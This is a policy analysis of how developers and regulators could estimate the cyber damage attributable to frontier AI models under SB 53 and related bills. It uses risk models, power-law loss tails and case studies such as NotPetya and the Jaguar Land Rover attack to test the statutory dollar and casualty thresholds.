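Developers can therefore test whether a model performs a stated task against a stated target and within a stated budget. But they have to infer how much it would help a tier of attackers, and that inference is much more reliable for novices than for experts. If a model takes over a network by itself in 30% of attempts, a novice with the same access and tools who gives it the goal and lets it work should do about as well. If novices succeed 2% of the time unaided, the uplift is about 28 percentage points, and developers can estimate this without recruiting any novices. The 30% result is almost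 no help in estimating the uplift for a state team that already succeeds 40% of the time. The team might gain nothing from the model, or might use it to run a hundred operations at once.

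## Whether damage can be estimated before release

Developers can't test an AI model directly against a damage threshold such as SB 53's. A tester can watch the AI model take over a simulated network, but this causes no financial loss. A billion-dollar loss requires a real attacker, a real victim and usually some bad luck. Developers therefore have to use a *risk model*, a calculation that estimates how much harm would follow from what the AI model can do.

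In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want risk models to support concrete claims, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage a year. With reliable figures like these, a developer could apply a damage threshold before release almost as easily as a test-score threshold. Existing models are far from producing such figures, and they are weakest on the very large losses that a billion-dollar threshold covers.

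### From attackers to losses

To estimate how often attacks would pass SB 53's property threshold, a developer has to multiply four quantities:

billion-dollar attacks per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × share of successes that cost over $1 billion

The developer makes this estimate once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and the difference is what the model adds. Any of the four quantities can differ between the two estimates. A model that makes break-ins easier may also attract new criminals, let each criminal attack more often, or help one break-in spread to more victims.

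In the power company example, the model added five successful attacks a year, with an average loss of $6 million each. Given that average, anywhere from none to 6 in every 1,000 successful attacks could cause $1 billion in losses, because 0.006 × $1 billion is $6 million. The model might therefore add between zero and 0.03 billion-dollar blackouts a year, or at most one every 33 years. Better measurements of uplift would not show where the true figure falls in that range, because that depends on how losses are distributed around the average.

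### The Berkeley phishing network

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed that developers estimate cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, so new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others.

Their case study is phishing. The diagram includes the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filters, and its single outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues use it as an illustration and do not report a risk estimate from it, but they collect evidence that could supply the probabilities. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing.

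A small invented network shows how the calculation would work. Suppose filters stop 90% of traditional phishing emails and 70% of AI-written ones. Then 1.2% of the traditional emails lead to a click (10% delivered × 12% clicked), compared with 16.2% of the AI-written ones (30% delivered × 54% clicked). If criminals write half of their emails with AI, the overall click rate is 8.7%, and the probability that AI wrote a clicked email is about 93%.

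The result depends heavily on the defenders. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If the invented company's filters worked that well on AI-written emails, only about 1.5% of those emails would lead to a click, and most of the attackers' advantage would disappear. A test of the AI model's writing would give the same score with or without such filters.

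Jackson and colleagues would fill in the network's probabilities from model evaluations, incident data and expert opinion. They can count an expert's estimate as a certain number of observations, more if the expert is confident, so that real data can gradually outweigh it. But they concede that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They also warn that industry reports, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell products.

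To check a damage threshold, the network would have to extend from the opened email to a stolen password, then to control of the company's systems, and finally to a loss in dollars. Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks suit rare catastrophes because they don't require a history of past ones. Experts can list the conditions for an unprecedented attack and connect them in a diagram, but they also have to put a probability on each connection, and they have the least data for the connections closest to the catastrophe.

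### SaferAI's estimates in dollars

Researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, have estimated damage in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of attacks ranging from amateurs redirecting invoices to state services sabotaging a power grid. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step.

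The example published in full concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in public-facing web applications, steal data and then encrypt the originals. The table gives the inputs for a scenario in which AI gives the attackers little or no help.

| Input | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
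|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | No single range | 6.4% | No single range |
| Ransom per success, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × about $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

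Murray and colleagues estimated each input separately. To count the groups, they started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 80 of the 200 attacked companies of this size, that 32 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 got in through software flaws. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 a year from the group's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200 a year.

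The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, so small errors in estimating each step compound. If AI made each step a tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked each input to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, the second of which tests models on real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its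 answers for implausible values.

Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are tenuous. For example, the estimated share of victims who pay a ransom depends on an AI's Cybench score, because the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the ransomware would encrypt files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

### How wide the estimates are

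Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware scenario 100,000 times with inputs drawn from the simulated experts' ranges. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely damage was about $103 million a year, but the 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times higher.

For an AI able to solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the effect of a large advance in AI was much smaller than the uncertainty already in the estimate. The tasks may also be too easy to measure what current models can do, since Claude Mythos Preview has solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic gave it.

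The human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total ransomware risk more than ten times that of the simulated experts, and they assigned more probability to very large losses. The two groups mostly agreed about the probability of each step, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which laboratory tests help least to estimate. The simulated experts' estimates of these quantities were up to 70% lower.

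Current AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by a leading state service and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, who sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so the estimated damage from espionage could fall even if AI did not hinder spies.

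They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which is sensible, and hope that publishing them will help experts find exactly where they disagree. The method also leaves out things that a developer would need for a release decision. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so it does not account for safeguards or for limiting access to vetted customers. It also omits new defenses. It works poorly for attacks that nobody has yet attempted, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers, which is zero for those attacks.

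Even with perfect inputs, these risk models would not show whether a single incident could reach SB 53's thresholds, because they estimate expected damage per year. Each attack in the ransomware scenario costs at most a few million dollars, so it would take hundreds of attacks to cause $1.75 billion of damage in a year, and none would come close to the law's dollar threshold. The models also measure all harm in dollars, so they do not estimate how often an attack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

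One of the nine scenarios describes a single attack on the statutory scale. State attackers aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses open the circuit breakers at about 30 substations of a large electricity company, and about a million customers lose power. A damage threshold is meant to cover this kind of attack, but the estimates of how much AI would help come from the simulated experts.

### Why the largest losses decide the answer

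Murray and colleagues recognize that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. They asked experts for likely values and plausible ranges but did not estimate the tail separately, and people answering such questions are bad at allowing for extreme events.

An invented example shows how much the tail can matter. Suppose an AI model leads to 200 extra successful attacks a year, each costing at least $1 million, and the losses follow a power law:

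share of attacks costing more than *x* = ($1 million ÷ *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly attacks become rarer as losses grow. If *a* is 1, 10% of the attacks cost more than $10 million, 1% cost more than $100 million, and 0.1% cost more than $1 billion. The model then adds 0.2 attacks a year that cost more than $1 billion (200 × 0.001). If *a* is 0.7, about 0.8% of the attacks cost more than $1 billion, and the model adds 1.6 a year.

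| Exponent | Share of attacks above $1 billion | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

All three rows describe the same AI model, with the same test scores and the same 200 extra attacks. Most people would call an 80% chance of a billion-dollar attack material, and probably an 18% chance too. With an exponent of 1.5, a billion-dollar attack would happen about once in 160 years, and a developer could reasonably argue that the risk was immaterial. Whether the risk is material therefore depends on the exponent, which no evaluation of the AI model measures.

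Errors in the tail also matter more than errors in the other inputs. If testers overestimate the number of extra attacks by a factor of two, the final answer is off by the same factor, but an error of 0.3 in the tail's exponent makes it wrong by a factor of about eight.

Analysts could estimate the exponent from past attacks, but they would need many of them. With 50 recorded losses above $1 million and a best estimate of 1, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. Across that range, billion-dollar attacks in the example would happen anywhere from 1.4 times a year to about once every 34 years. Real losses might also follow a different curve.

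Past losses may be a poor guide to future damage, because AI could make the worst attacks more damaging as well as making attacks more frequent. A criminal who used to break into one utility at a time might use an AI agent to break into every customer of a software supplier at once. Testers can check whether an AI model can spread an attack this way, but they cannot learn from the model how many companies use the same software, whether their backups work or how long a city can manage without power.

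A power law is also a problem for thresholds based on average damage. With an exponent of 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute as much to the average as losses between $1 million and $10 million, even though they are a thousand times rarer. With an exponent of 0.7, the larger losses contribute about eight times as much. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the analyst assumes a maximum possible loss, and that maximum then largely determines the average.

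### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries also set limits on disasters that they cannot observe in a test. The American aviation limit allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues calculate in their methodology paper that an aircraft would have to fly without a break for 114,155 years to log that many hours. A manufacturer can't show by flying that it meets the limit, so it too has to rely on a risk model.

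Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear limits, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Operators must reduce risks between those limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

These rules pair a harm with a probability and a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a plant-year, which makes the limit usable. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the aviation limit allows one such failure every 333 years across the whole fleet. A similar cyber rule might prohibit an AI model from adding more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that destroys $1 billion of property. A developer that estimated the added chance at 1 in 200 would know that its model exceeded the limit.

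The precedents do not yet show that such a rule would work for cyberattacks. Engineers can test aircraft parts for metal fatigue thousands of times, but cyberattacks are harder to predict because attackers look for the weakest target and change their methods when defenders respond. The data on cyberattacks are also much worse, because victims often keep quiet and most failed attempts go unrecorded.

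In the British nuclear rules, the band between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk spans a factor of 100. SaferAI's range for ransomware, a common crime with years of records, spans a factor of about 200. If estimates of catastrophic attacks were equally uncertain, a single estimate could extend from below the band to above it. Raman and colleagues write that estimates of rare or novel catastrophes in general may produce a very broad range and no clear line, so they recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

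A numerical limit can still be useful when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues argue that it can prevent motivated reasoning, because a company that has to state its limit in advance can't decide that the risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In aviation and nuclear power, the limit is fixed and regulators can at least dispute the estimate, but a company that chooses both can adjust either one.

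### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how likely a risk must be to count as "material" and over what period to measure it. Developers also have to make several less obvious choices.

A developer has to choose which part of an uncertain estimate to use. With a result like SaferAI's, it could report the most likely damage of $103 million or the 1-in-20 chance of more than $1.75 billion. Both would be honest, but they would give readers very different impressions of the risk. Following Raman and colleagues' advice on margins of safety would mean giving more weight to the higher figure, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

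Another question is whether to assess each AI model separately. If ten models each carry an independent 1% chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year is nearly 10%. This is another example of risk creep, since each developer could call its own 1% immaterial.

SB 53's cyber clause covers only attacks that take place without meaningful human supervision, so the developer also has to estimate what share of the billion-dollar attacks would be unsupervised. In the invented example with 1.6 attacks of that size a year, the clause would cover 0.8 a year if half were unsupervised and 0.08 if a twentieth were. No public data set measures this share, and it will change as attackers delegate more work to their AI agents.

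Jackson and colleagues found that the cyber thresholds in companies' voluntary frameworks generally lack explicit probabilities. xAI's framework does give figures for the harm from catastrophic misuse: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

A developer's judgment is also hard to disprove afterwards. If the developer puts the risk at 1% a year and a billion-dollar attack happens in the first year, it can say it was unlucky. Ten years without an attack would prove little either, because an AI model with a 10% annual risk would get through ten years without one about 35% of the time. Predictions about common attacks are easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that if a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and recorded losses don't change, researchers can find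 the mistake.

### Do courts and insurers need exact odds?

A defender of SB 53 could reply that the law has never required exact probabilities. Courts regularly decide whether a harm was foreseeable, and insurers sell policies against cyberattacks even though nobody knows the odds of a very large one.

The stronger part of this argument concerns courts, which can decide whether someone took reasonable care without putting numbers on the risk. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. He put no number on any of the three, and still concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer. Suppose the developer's own tests showed that a model could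 spread through billing software to 400 utilities without supervision, and the developer ignored this in its risk assessment. The judge could find the assessment unreasonable without knowing the exponent of a power law.

But courts usually consider harm that has already happened, so they know who the victim was and how the attack worked. They can also compare a dispute with many earlier ones, and catastrophic AI cyberattacks have no such body of cases. Hand's precaution was also cheap, whereas withholding a useful AI model for six months may cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive defenders of a tool. A rough sense that the danger is real may therefore not be enough to decide whether the delay is worthwhile.

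Insurers are a weaker precedent because they can limit what they pay. Under a policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer owes at most that amount, whether the attack costs the victim $20 million or $2 billion. Insurers can also exclude some kinds of attack and raise their prices the following year. Their main worry is that one attack will hit many customers at once, and they can reduce that exposure by selling fewer policies. The public has no policy limit, so it bears the losses that insurers have avoided, which are also the losses that risk models estimate worst.

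SB 53's wording can be used against a developer that ignores an obvious danger. It gives much less guidance to a careful developer whose estimates range from one billion-dollar attack in 160 years to three every two years. Such a developer could at least publish the number of attackers, the success rate, the assumed distribution of losses and the probability it treats as material. Outsiders could then dispute a particular number, which they can't do when the developer publishes only its conclusion that the risk is low.

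## How well each threshold matches the record of cyberattacks

Several cyberattacks have cost more than $1 billion. Applying the statutory definitions to them shows which harms the definitions cover.

### What six major attacks cost

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 public cost estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Many of the estimates come from popular articles that do not explain their methods, so Johansmeyer often had to use judgment to choose between them. The collection leaves out attacks on a single victim, however large.

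Two of the six attacks below, NotPetya and WannaCry, used worms, which are programs that spread between computers on their own. The other four were criminal attacks on individual organizations: a pipeline company that supplies fuel to the eastern United States, a company that processes American medical claims, a firm that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and a British carmaker.

| Attack | Best loss estimate and who made it | Kind of loss | Known deaths | Attacker |
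|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion (White House) | Wiped computers, rebuilding costs, lost sales | None | Russian military |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion (Cyence, a risk-modeling firm) | Locked computers, interrupted business | None confirmed | North Korean state |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No agreed total; the company paid a $4.4 million ransom | Ransom, several days without fuel deliveries | None | Criminal group |
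| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion (UnitedHealth, its owner) | Response costs, lost business | None confirmed | Criminal group |
| Synnovis, 2024 | £32.7 million, or about $40 million (Synnovis) | Recovery costs, lost business | One | Criminal group |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion, or $2.5 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit) | Mostly lost production | None | Criminals with links to the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters collective |

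The figure for Colonial Pipeline comes from CSIS's *Who Pays?*, and the dollar figure for Jaguar Land Rover comes from Risk & Insurance's *US Cyber Breach Costs Hit Record $10.2 Million*. Johansmeyer's figure for Change Healthcare is only $1.6 billion because it relies on a forecast from April 2024, two months after the attack. UnitedHealth's later total still leaves out the losses of hospitals and doctors who could not get their claims paid.

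No attack in 2026 appears to have a public loss estimate larger than Jaguar Land Rover's. Even the number of victims can be very uncertain. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the attackers who broke into Canvas, an education platform, in April 2026 claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings confirmed about 18,400.

NotPetya is the best documented of the six, but its total damage is still uncertain. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer could trace only $4.9 billion of the $10 billion to Ukraine and to named companies. A study by RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. Estimates of Ukraine's share also differ. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by ESET, a security company, that Ukraine suffered 80% of the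 damage. Johansmeyer's figure for Ukraine is at most $560 million, less than 6% of the total. This may be partly because Ukraine had most of the infected machines, while a few Western multinationals had the most expensive ones.

### If an AI model had acted alone

If an AI model had carried out each attack without human supervision and with the same results, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would cover the same attacks, because their clauses on unsupervised cyberattacks are nearly identical.

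| Attack | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Yes | Very probably | Whether more than 10% of the loss was property damage |
| WannaCry | Probably | Uncertain | Whether more than 25% of the loss was property damage |
| Colonial Pipeline | Uncertain | Probably not | The total loss, which nobody has established |
| Change Healthcare | Probably | Uncertain | Whether the cost of responding to an attack is property damage |
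| Synnovis | Probably not | No | The loss was about 4% of $1 billion, with one known death |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Probably | Probably not | Whether lost production is property damage |

Lost income matters most in the Jaguar Land Rover case. The attack stopped production for five weeks and affected more than 5,000 British organizations. To pass SB 53's threshold, more than 40% of the $2.5 billion loss would have to be property damage or loss. But BusinessCloud reports that most of it came from lost manufacturing output, and much of the rest fell on suppliers that had nobody to sell parts to. The attack was the most expensive in British history, but it would probably fall short of the threshold even if an AI model had carried it out alone. SB 1047's broader wording would have made lost production easier to count.

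Jaguar Land Rover isn't unusual in this respect. Business interruption accounts for more than half the value of cyber insurance claims, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). If half of a typical loss is lost income and the law does not count it, a typical attack would have to cause at least $2 billion in total losses to reach a $1 billion threshold.

NotPetya would probably meet the threshold anyway because total losses were so large and the worm destroyed data on the machines it infected. In the first months after the attack, the drug company Merck lost $135 million in sales and had $175 million in additional costs, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. These additional costs may not all count as property damage, since such costs can include overtime, consultants and shipping as well as new computers.

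Public accounts often mix property damage with other losses. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing computers and servers. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing Maersk's quarterly filing, described $200 million to $300 million as lost revenue and cleanup costs. Nearly all of Maersk's loss is property damage under Fortune's description, but perhaps very little is under the Council's.

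UnitedHealth classed about $2.2 billion of its $3.1 billion in losses from the Change Healthcare attack as the direct cost of responding to it. If rebuilding a computer system counts as repairing damaged property, the attack might pass SB 53's threshold even without counting lost income. If only the erased or stolen data counts, someone would have to estimate its value.

Whether the victim is critical infrastructure makes no difference in these examples, because SB 1047 covered attacks on any target if they were carried out with limited human oversight. The type of victim does matter when a human is in charge, as humans were in all six real attacks. A criminal who used a model's precise instructions to shut down Colonial Pipeline would have met SB 1047's infrastructure requirement, and only the size of the damage would have been in dispute. Using such instructions to do $2.5 billion of damage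 to a carmaker would not have met that requirement.

Under SB 53, human direction could exclude all six attacks. The two worms spread without supervision after their release, but the law applies to what the model does, and a model that only wrote the worm for a Russian officer to release would not have carried out the attack. The FRONTIER Act might cover that case because a destructive worm is a plausible "cyber weapon". It's less clear that the act would cover human-directed versions of the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, in which criminals got in with stolen passwords, though the ransomware they used afterwards might count as a weapon.

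### When linked intrusions are one incident

The damage attributed to a cyberattack can depend on which incidents are counted together. The British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods disclosed breaches in spring 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the first two breaches as one event costing £270 million to £440 million and left out Harrods, according to Leiserson (2025) in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. Risk & Insurance's *How 2025’s Most Damaging Cyberattacks Exposed Digital Fragility* reports that the insurer Tokio Marine HCC saw all three as signs of a coordinated campaign.

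Marks & Spencer's own loss was about $406 million, below SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. At the same exchange rate, the Centre's range for the two retailers together is about $365 million to $595 million. An unsupervised AI model that attacked both could have met SB 1047's threshold at the top of that range, but only if a court counted the two intrusions together. Marks & Spencer's loss and the combined range are both well below $1 billion.

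NotPetya had victims in more than 60 countries, but a court could reasonably treat it as a single incident because its operators released one program in one operation. If an AI agent chose 60 companies one at a time and used a different method on each, it would be harder to call the attacks a single incident, even if they did more damage.

### Thefts, secrets and hospital deaths

A thousand thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total. Stolen money counts as lost property, but each theft reaches only 0.2% of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The thefts would meet it only if a court treated them as a single incident. SB 1047 could have allowed the losses to be combined if the thefts formed a series of attacks on critical infrastructure.

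This pattern is much closer to ordinary cybercrime than NotPetya is. According to IBM (2026), AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. At that average, 167 breaches cost about $1 billion. *IRIS 2025* (2026), by the cyber-loss research firm Cyentia Institute, counts about 3,000 significant publicly known incidents a quarter and puts the median loss at almost $3 million. Half of the losses are at or above the median, so if the incidents with known losses are typical, 12,000 incidents a year cost at least about $18 billion (6,000 × $3 million), even if none of them passes $1 billion.

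European law has a similar gap. *Between Solidarity and Subsidiarity* (2026), from the cyber-operations tracker EuRepoC, found that individual operations in the EU often stayed below the formal threshold for a "large-scale" incident but still added to the strain on the whole system. There were slightly fewer operations in 2025, but they affected more targets.

A threshold based on help to low-skilled attackers covers the thousand thefts better. If a model lets novices steal $2 million from companies they could not otherwise have broken into, it meets the threshold on the first theft.

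A different problem is that espionage can do serious harm while causing little recorded property loss. In September 2025, hackers affiliated with China were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Cisco equipment, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025). The American cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to install fixes because of an "unacceptable risk" to government systems. If an AI model used such a flaw to copy a defense ministry's war plans, the recorded property loss might be only the cost of cleaning a few servers, because war plans, unlike trade secrets, have no market price.

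The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the U.S. economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, though it warned that the data were poor. The estimate included espionage, such as the theft of trade secrets and sensitive strategic information. Applying SB 53 to espionage would require a dollar figure for a single theft, and a national total is little help in producing one.

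SB 1047 had a catch-all for comparably severe harms that might have covered the war plans, but SB 53 has no such provision. A task threshold matches the record better. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, applies whether an attacker uses the model's exploits to destroy data or to copy it. Thresholds that apply only when a model helps novices are a worse match, because intelligence services are already skilled.

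Hospital outages can cause deaths that doctors cannot trace to the outage. The attack on Synnovis postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later, one of the hospital trusts said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Investigators can link a death to an attack in this way only when the medical records show a specific delay. If a patient died because every nurse on the ward was busy copying out notes by hand, the death would probably never be counted as a result of the attack.

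Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota compared patients at hospitals before and during ransomware attacks to look for such deaths. In 2023 they estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance program mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That total comes from many attacks, so it does not mean that any single attack passed SB 53's threshold of 50 people.

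Suppose an AI model shuts down the hospitals of a large region while they have 6,000 inpatients, and the death rate rises from 3% to 4%. The hospitals would normally expect 180 deaths, but 240 patients die. The best estimate of deaths from the attack is 60, which is above the threshold of 50. But the usual 95% range is about 30 to 90, so even good data would not show whether the attack had crossed the threshold.

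How a court treats the evidence could matter even more. Of the 240 patients who died, 180 would probably have died anyway, so with no other information, each death has only a 25% chance of being due to the attack. A court that required proof that the attack probably caused each patient's death would count none of them, while one that accepted the statistical total would count 60. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies. Serious injuries also count, but they are harder to find in hospital records than deaths.

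### How official bodies size an attack

Governments and insurers already rate cyberattacks, but rarely by property damage alone. The Cyber Monitoring Centre uses a five-category scale based on the cost to the British economy and the number of people or organizations affected. According to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, category one starts at £100 million and category five covers losses above £5 billion. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) reports that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was rated category three, which covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion.

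Category three therefore starts at a figure close to SB 53's, but the Centre counts much more toward it. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists business interruption at the victim and its suppliers, incident response, and rebuilding IT systems among the Centre's six cost measures. A legislator who wanted the dollar threshold to cover all the economic harm could copy this list.

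The number of victims is a poor guide to an attack's cost. According to Computer Weekly, the Centre found in a 2024 trial run that some of the most widely discussed attacks had not done the most damage to the British economy. One example was the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file transfer service, which affected more than 2,000 organizations and exposed data on about 64 million people. Published estimates of its worldwide cost range from $1 billion to $15.8 billion, and Johansmeyer chose the lowest.

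Some government scales do not use money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reserves its top category for attacks that lead to "severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life", according to ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system*. New Zealand rates an incident as "highly significant" if it affects key sensitive data or disrupts essential services at nationally important organizations. New Zealand had three such incidents in the first quarter of 2026, according to its NCSC's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). This approach can cover espionage and hospital outages that a dollar figure misses, but officials have to decide what counts as "key" or "essential".

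Economists who study cyber insurance have proposed a much higher threshold, which The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* describes as 0.2% to 2% of a country's gross domestic product. For the United States, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion, even the lower figure is about $60 billion, or 60 times SB 53's threshold. Only two worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, have reached 0.2% of American output. But 22 of Johansmeyer's 24 events cost at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars when lost income is included. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is therefore not absurdly high for total economic loss, though it is very demanding when a law counts only property.

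Damage estimates also take a long time to settle. The Cyber Monitoring Centre aims to rate an event within 30 days, but it took about two months to rate the attacks on the British retailers and nearly as long to rate the one on Jaguar Land Rover. Even then, Wells (2025) reported an estimated cost of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion for the Jaguar Land Rover attack, with a warning that it could be higher.

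SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. By then, there may be no estimate of whether an attack has caused more than $1 billion in damage. A cautious developer would report early, but another could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until a credible estimate exceeded the threshold.

The first figures for a large attack are often far too low. By late 2017, companies had reported combined NotPetya losses of $1.2 billion. The White House estimate of $10 billion became public in 2018, and the RAND range followed in 2022. FedEx first reported a loss of $300 million, but Johansmeyer later put it at $1 billion. In 2020 some victims were still in court with insurers that had refused to pay because they regarded NotPetya as an act of war (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). These delays matter less for penalties than for incident reports,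 because a court can wait for better figures.

### Does attacker skill predict damage?

Attacker-skill thresholds assume that a model is more dangerous if it lets people work like more capable attackers. The six attacks in the table offer only slight support for this. The two attacks by states have the two largest loss estimates, but that would happen one time in 15 if the type of attacker had no effect on damage. The six are also famous because they were costly or disruptive. A fair comparison would include the many state and criminal operations that did little damage.

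Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) provides more systematic data, covering 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019. The losses totaled $18 billion, with a median of $47 million, and five exceeded $1 billion. State-affiliated attackers were responsible for one in five events and 43% of the losses, according to an announcement by the institute. That is an average of about $375 million per state-affiliated event and $125 million for each of the others.

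NotPetya accounts for nearly a fifth of the $18 billion. Without it, the states' share of the losses falls to about 30%. A follow-up, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), looked at the 50 largest incidents that spread to several organizations. States were again behind one in five incidents and caused 58% of the losses. The two studies draw on the same database of losses, so they are not independent evidence.

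In Johansmeyer's longer record, by contrast, only three of the 24 events were state operations, and they account for about $40 billion (11%) of some $356 billion in inflation-adjusted losses. Most of the remaining damage came from worms in the early 2000s, some of which had modest origins. A college student in Manila wrote ILOVEYOU, which cost an estimated $15 billion in 2000.

The states' share of losses is far higher for recent events. Johansmeyer lists six since 2017, one of which was an accidental outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. NotPetya and WannaCry make up about 83% of the losses from the other five. But the list excludes single-victim attacks, and including the one on Jaguar Land Rover would lower the states' share by adding $2.5 billion to the losses caused by criminals.

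State attackers are also not necessarily skilled. NotPetya and WannaCry both relied on EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed and an unidentified group had leaked, so Russia and North Korea did not have to find the flaw themselves. These attacks are the best historical argument for measuring uplift, because a tool from leading experts made other attackers much more destructive. An AI model that can write such tools on request could have the same effect. However, Microsoft had released a fix before either attack, so victims' slowness in installing it also contributed to the damage.

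Most large losses do not require anything so advanced. Attacks on passwords and other credentials played a part in 25 of the 50 incidents in Cyentia's 2021 study, and those 25 account for 68% of the losses. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS Tsunami Webinar* concludes that states and organized criminals both play a major role but are "not using esoteric techniques". The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare logged in through remote-access systems that lacked multi-factor authentication. One security executive told Stevenson that the 2026 attack on FIFA seemed to depend on someone impersonating an employee.

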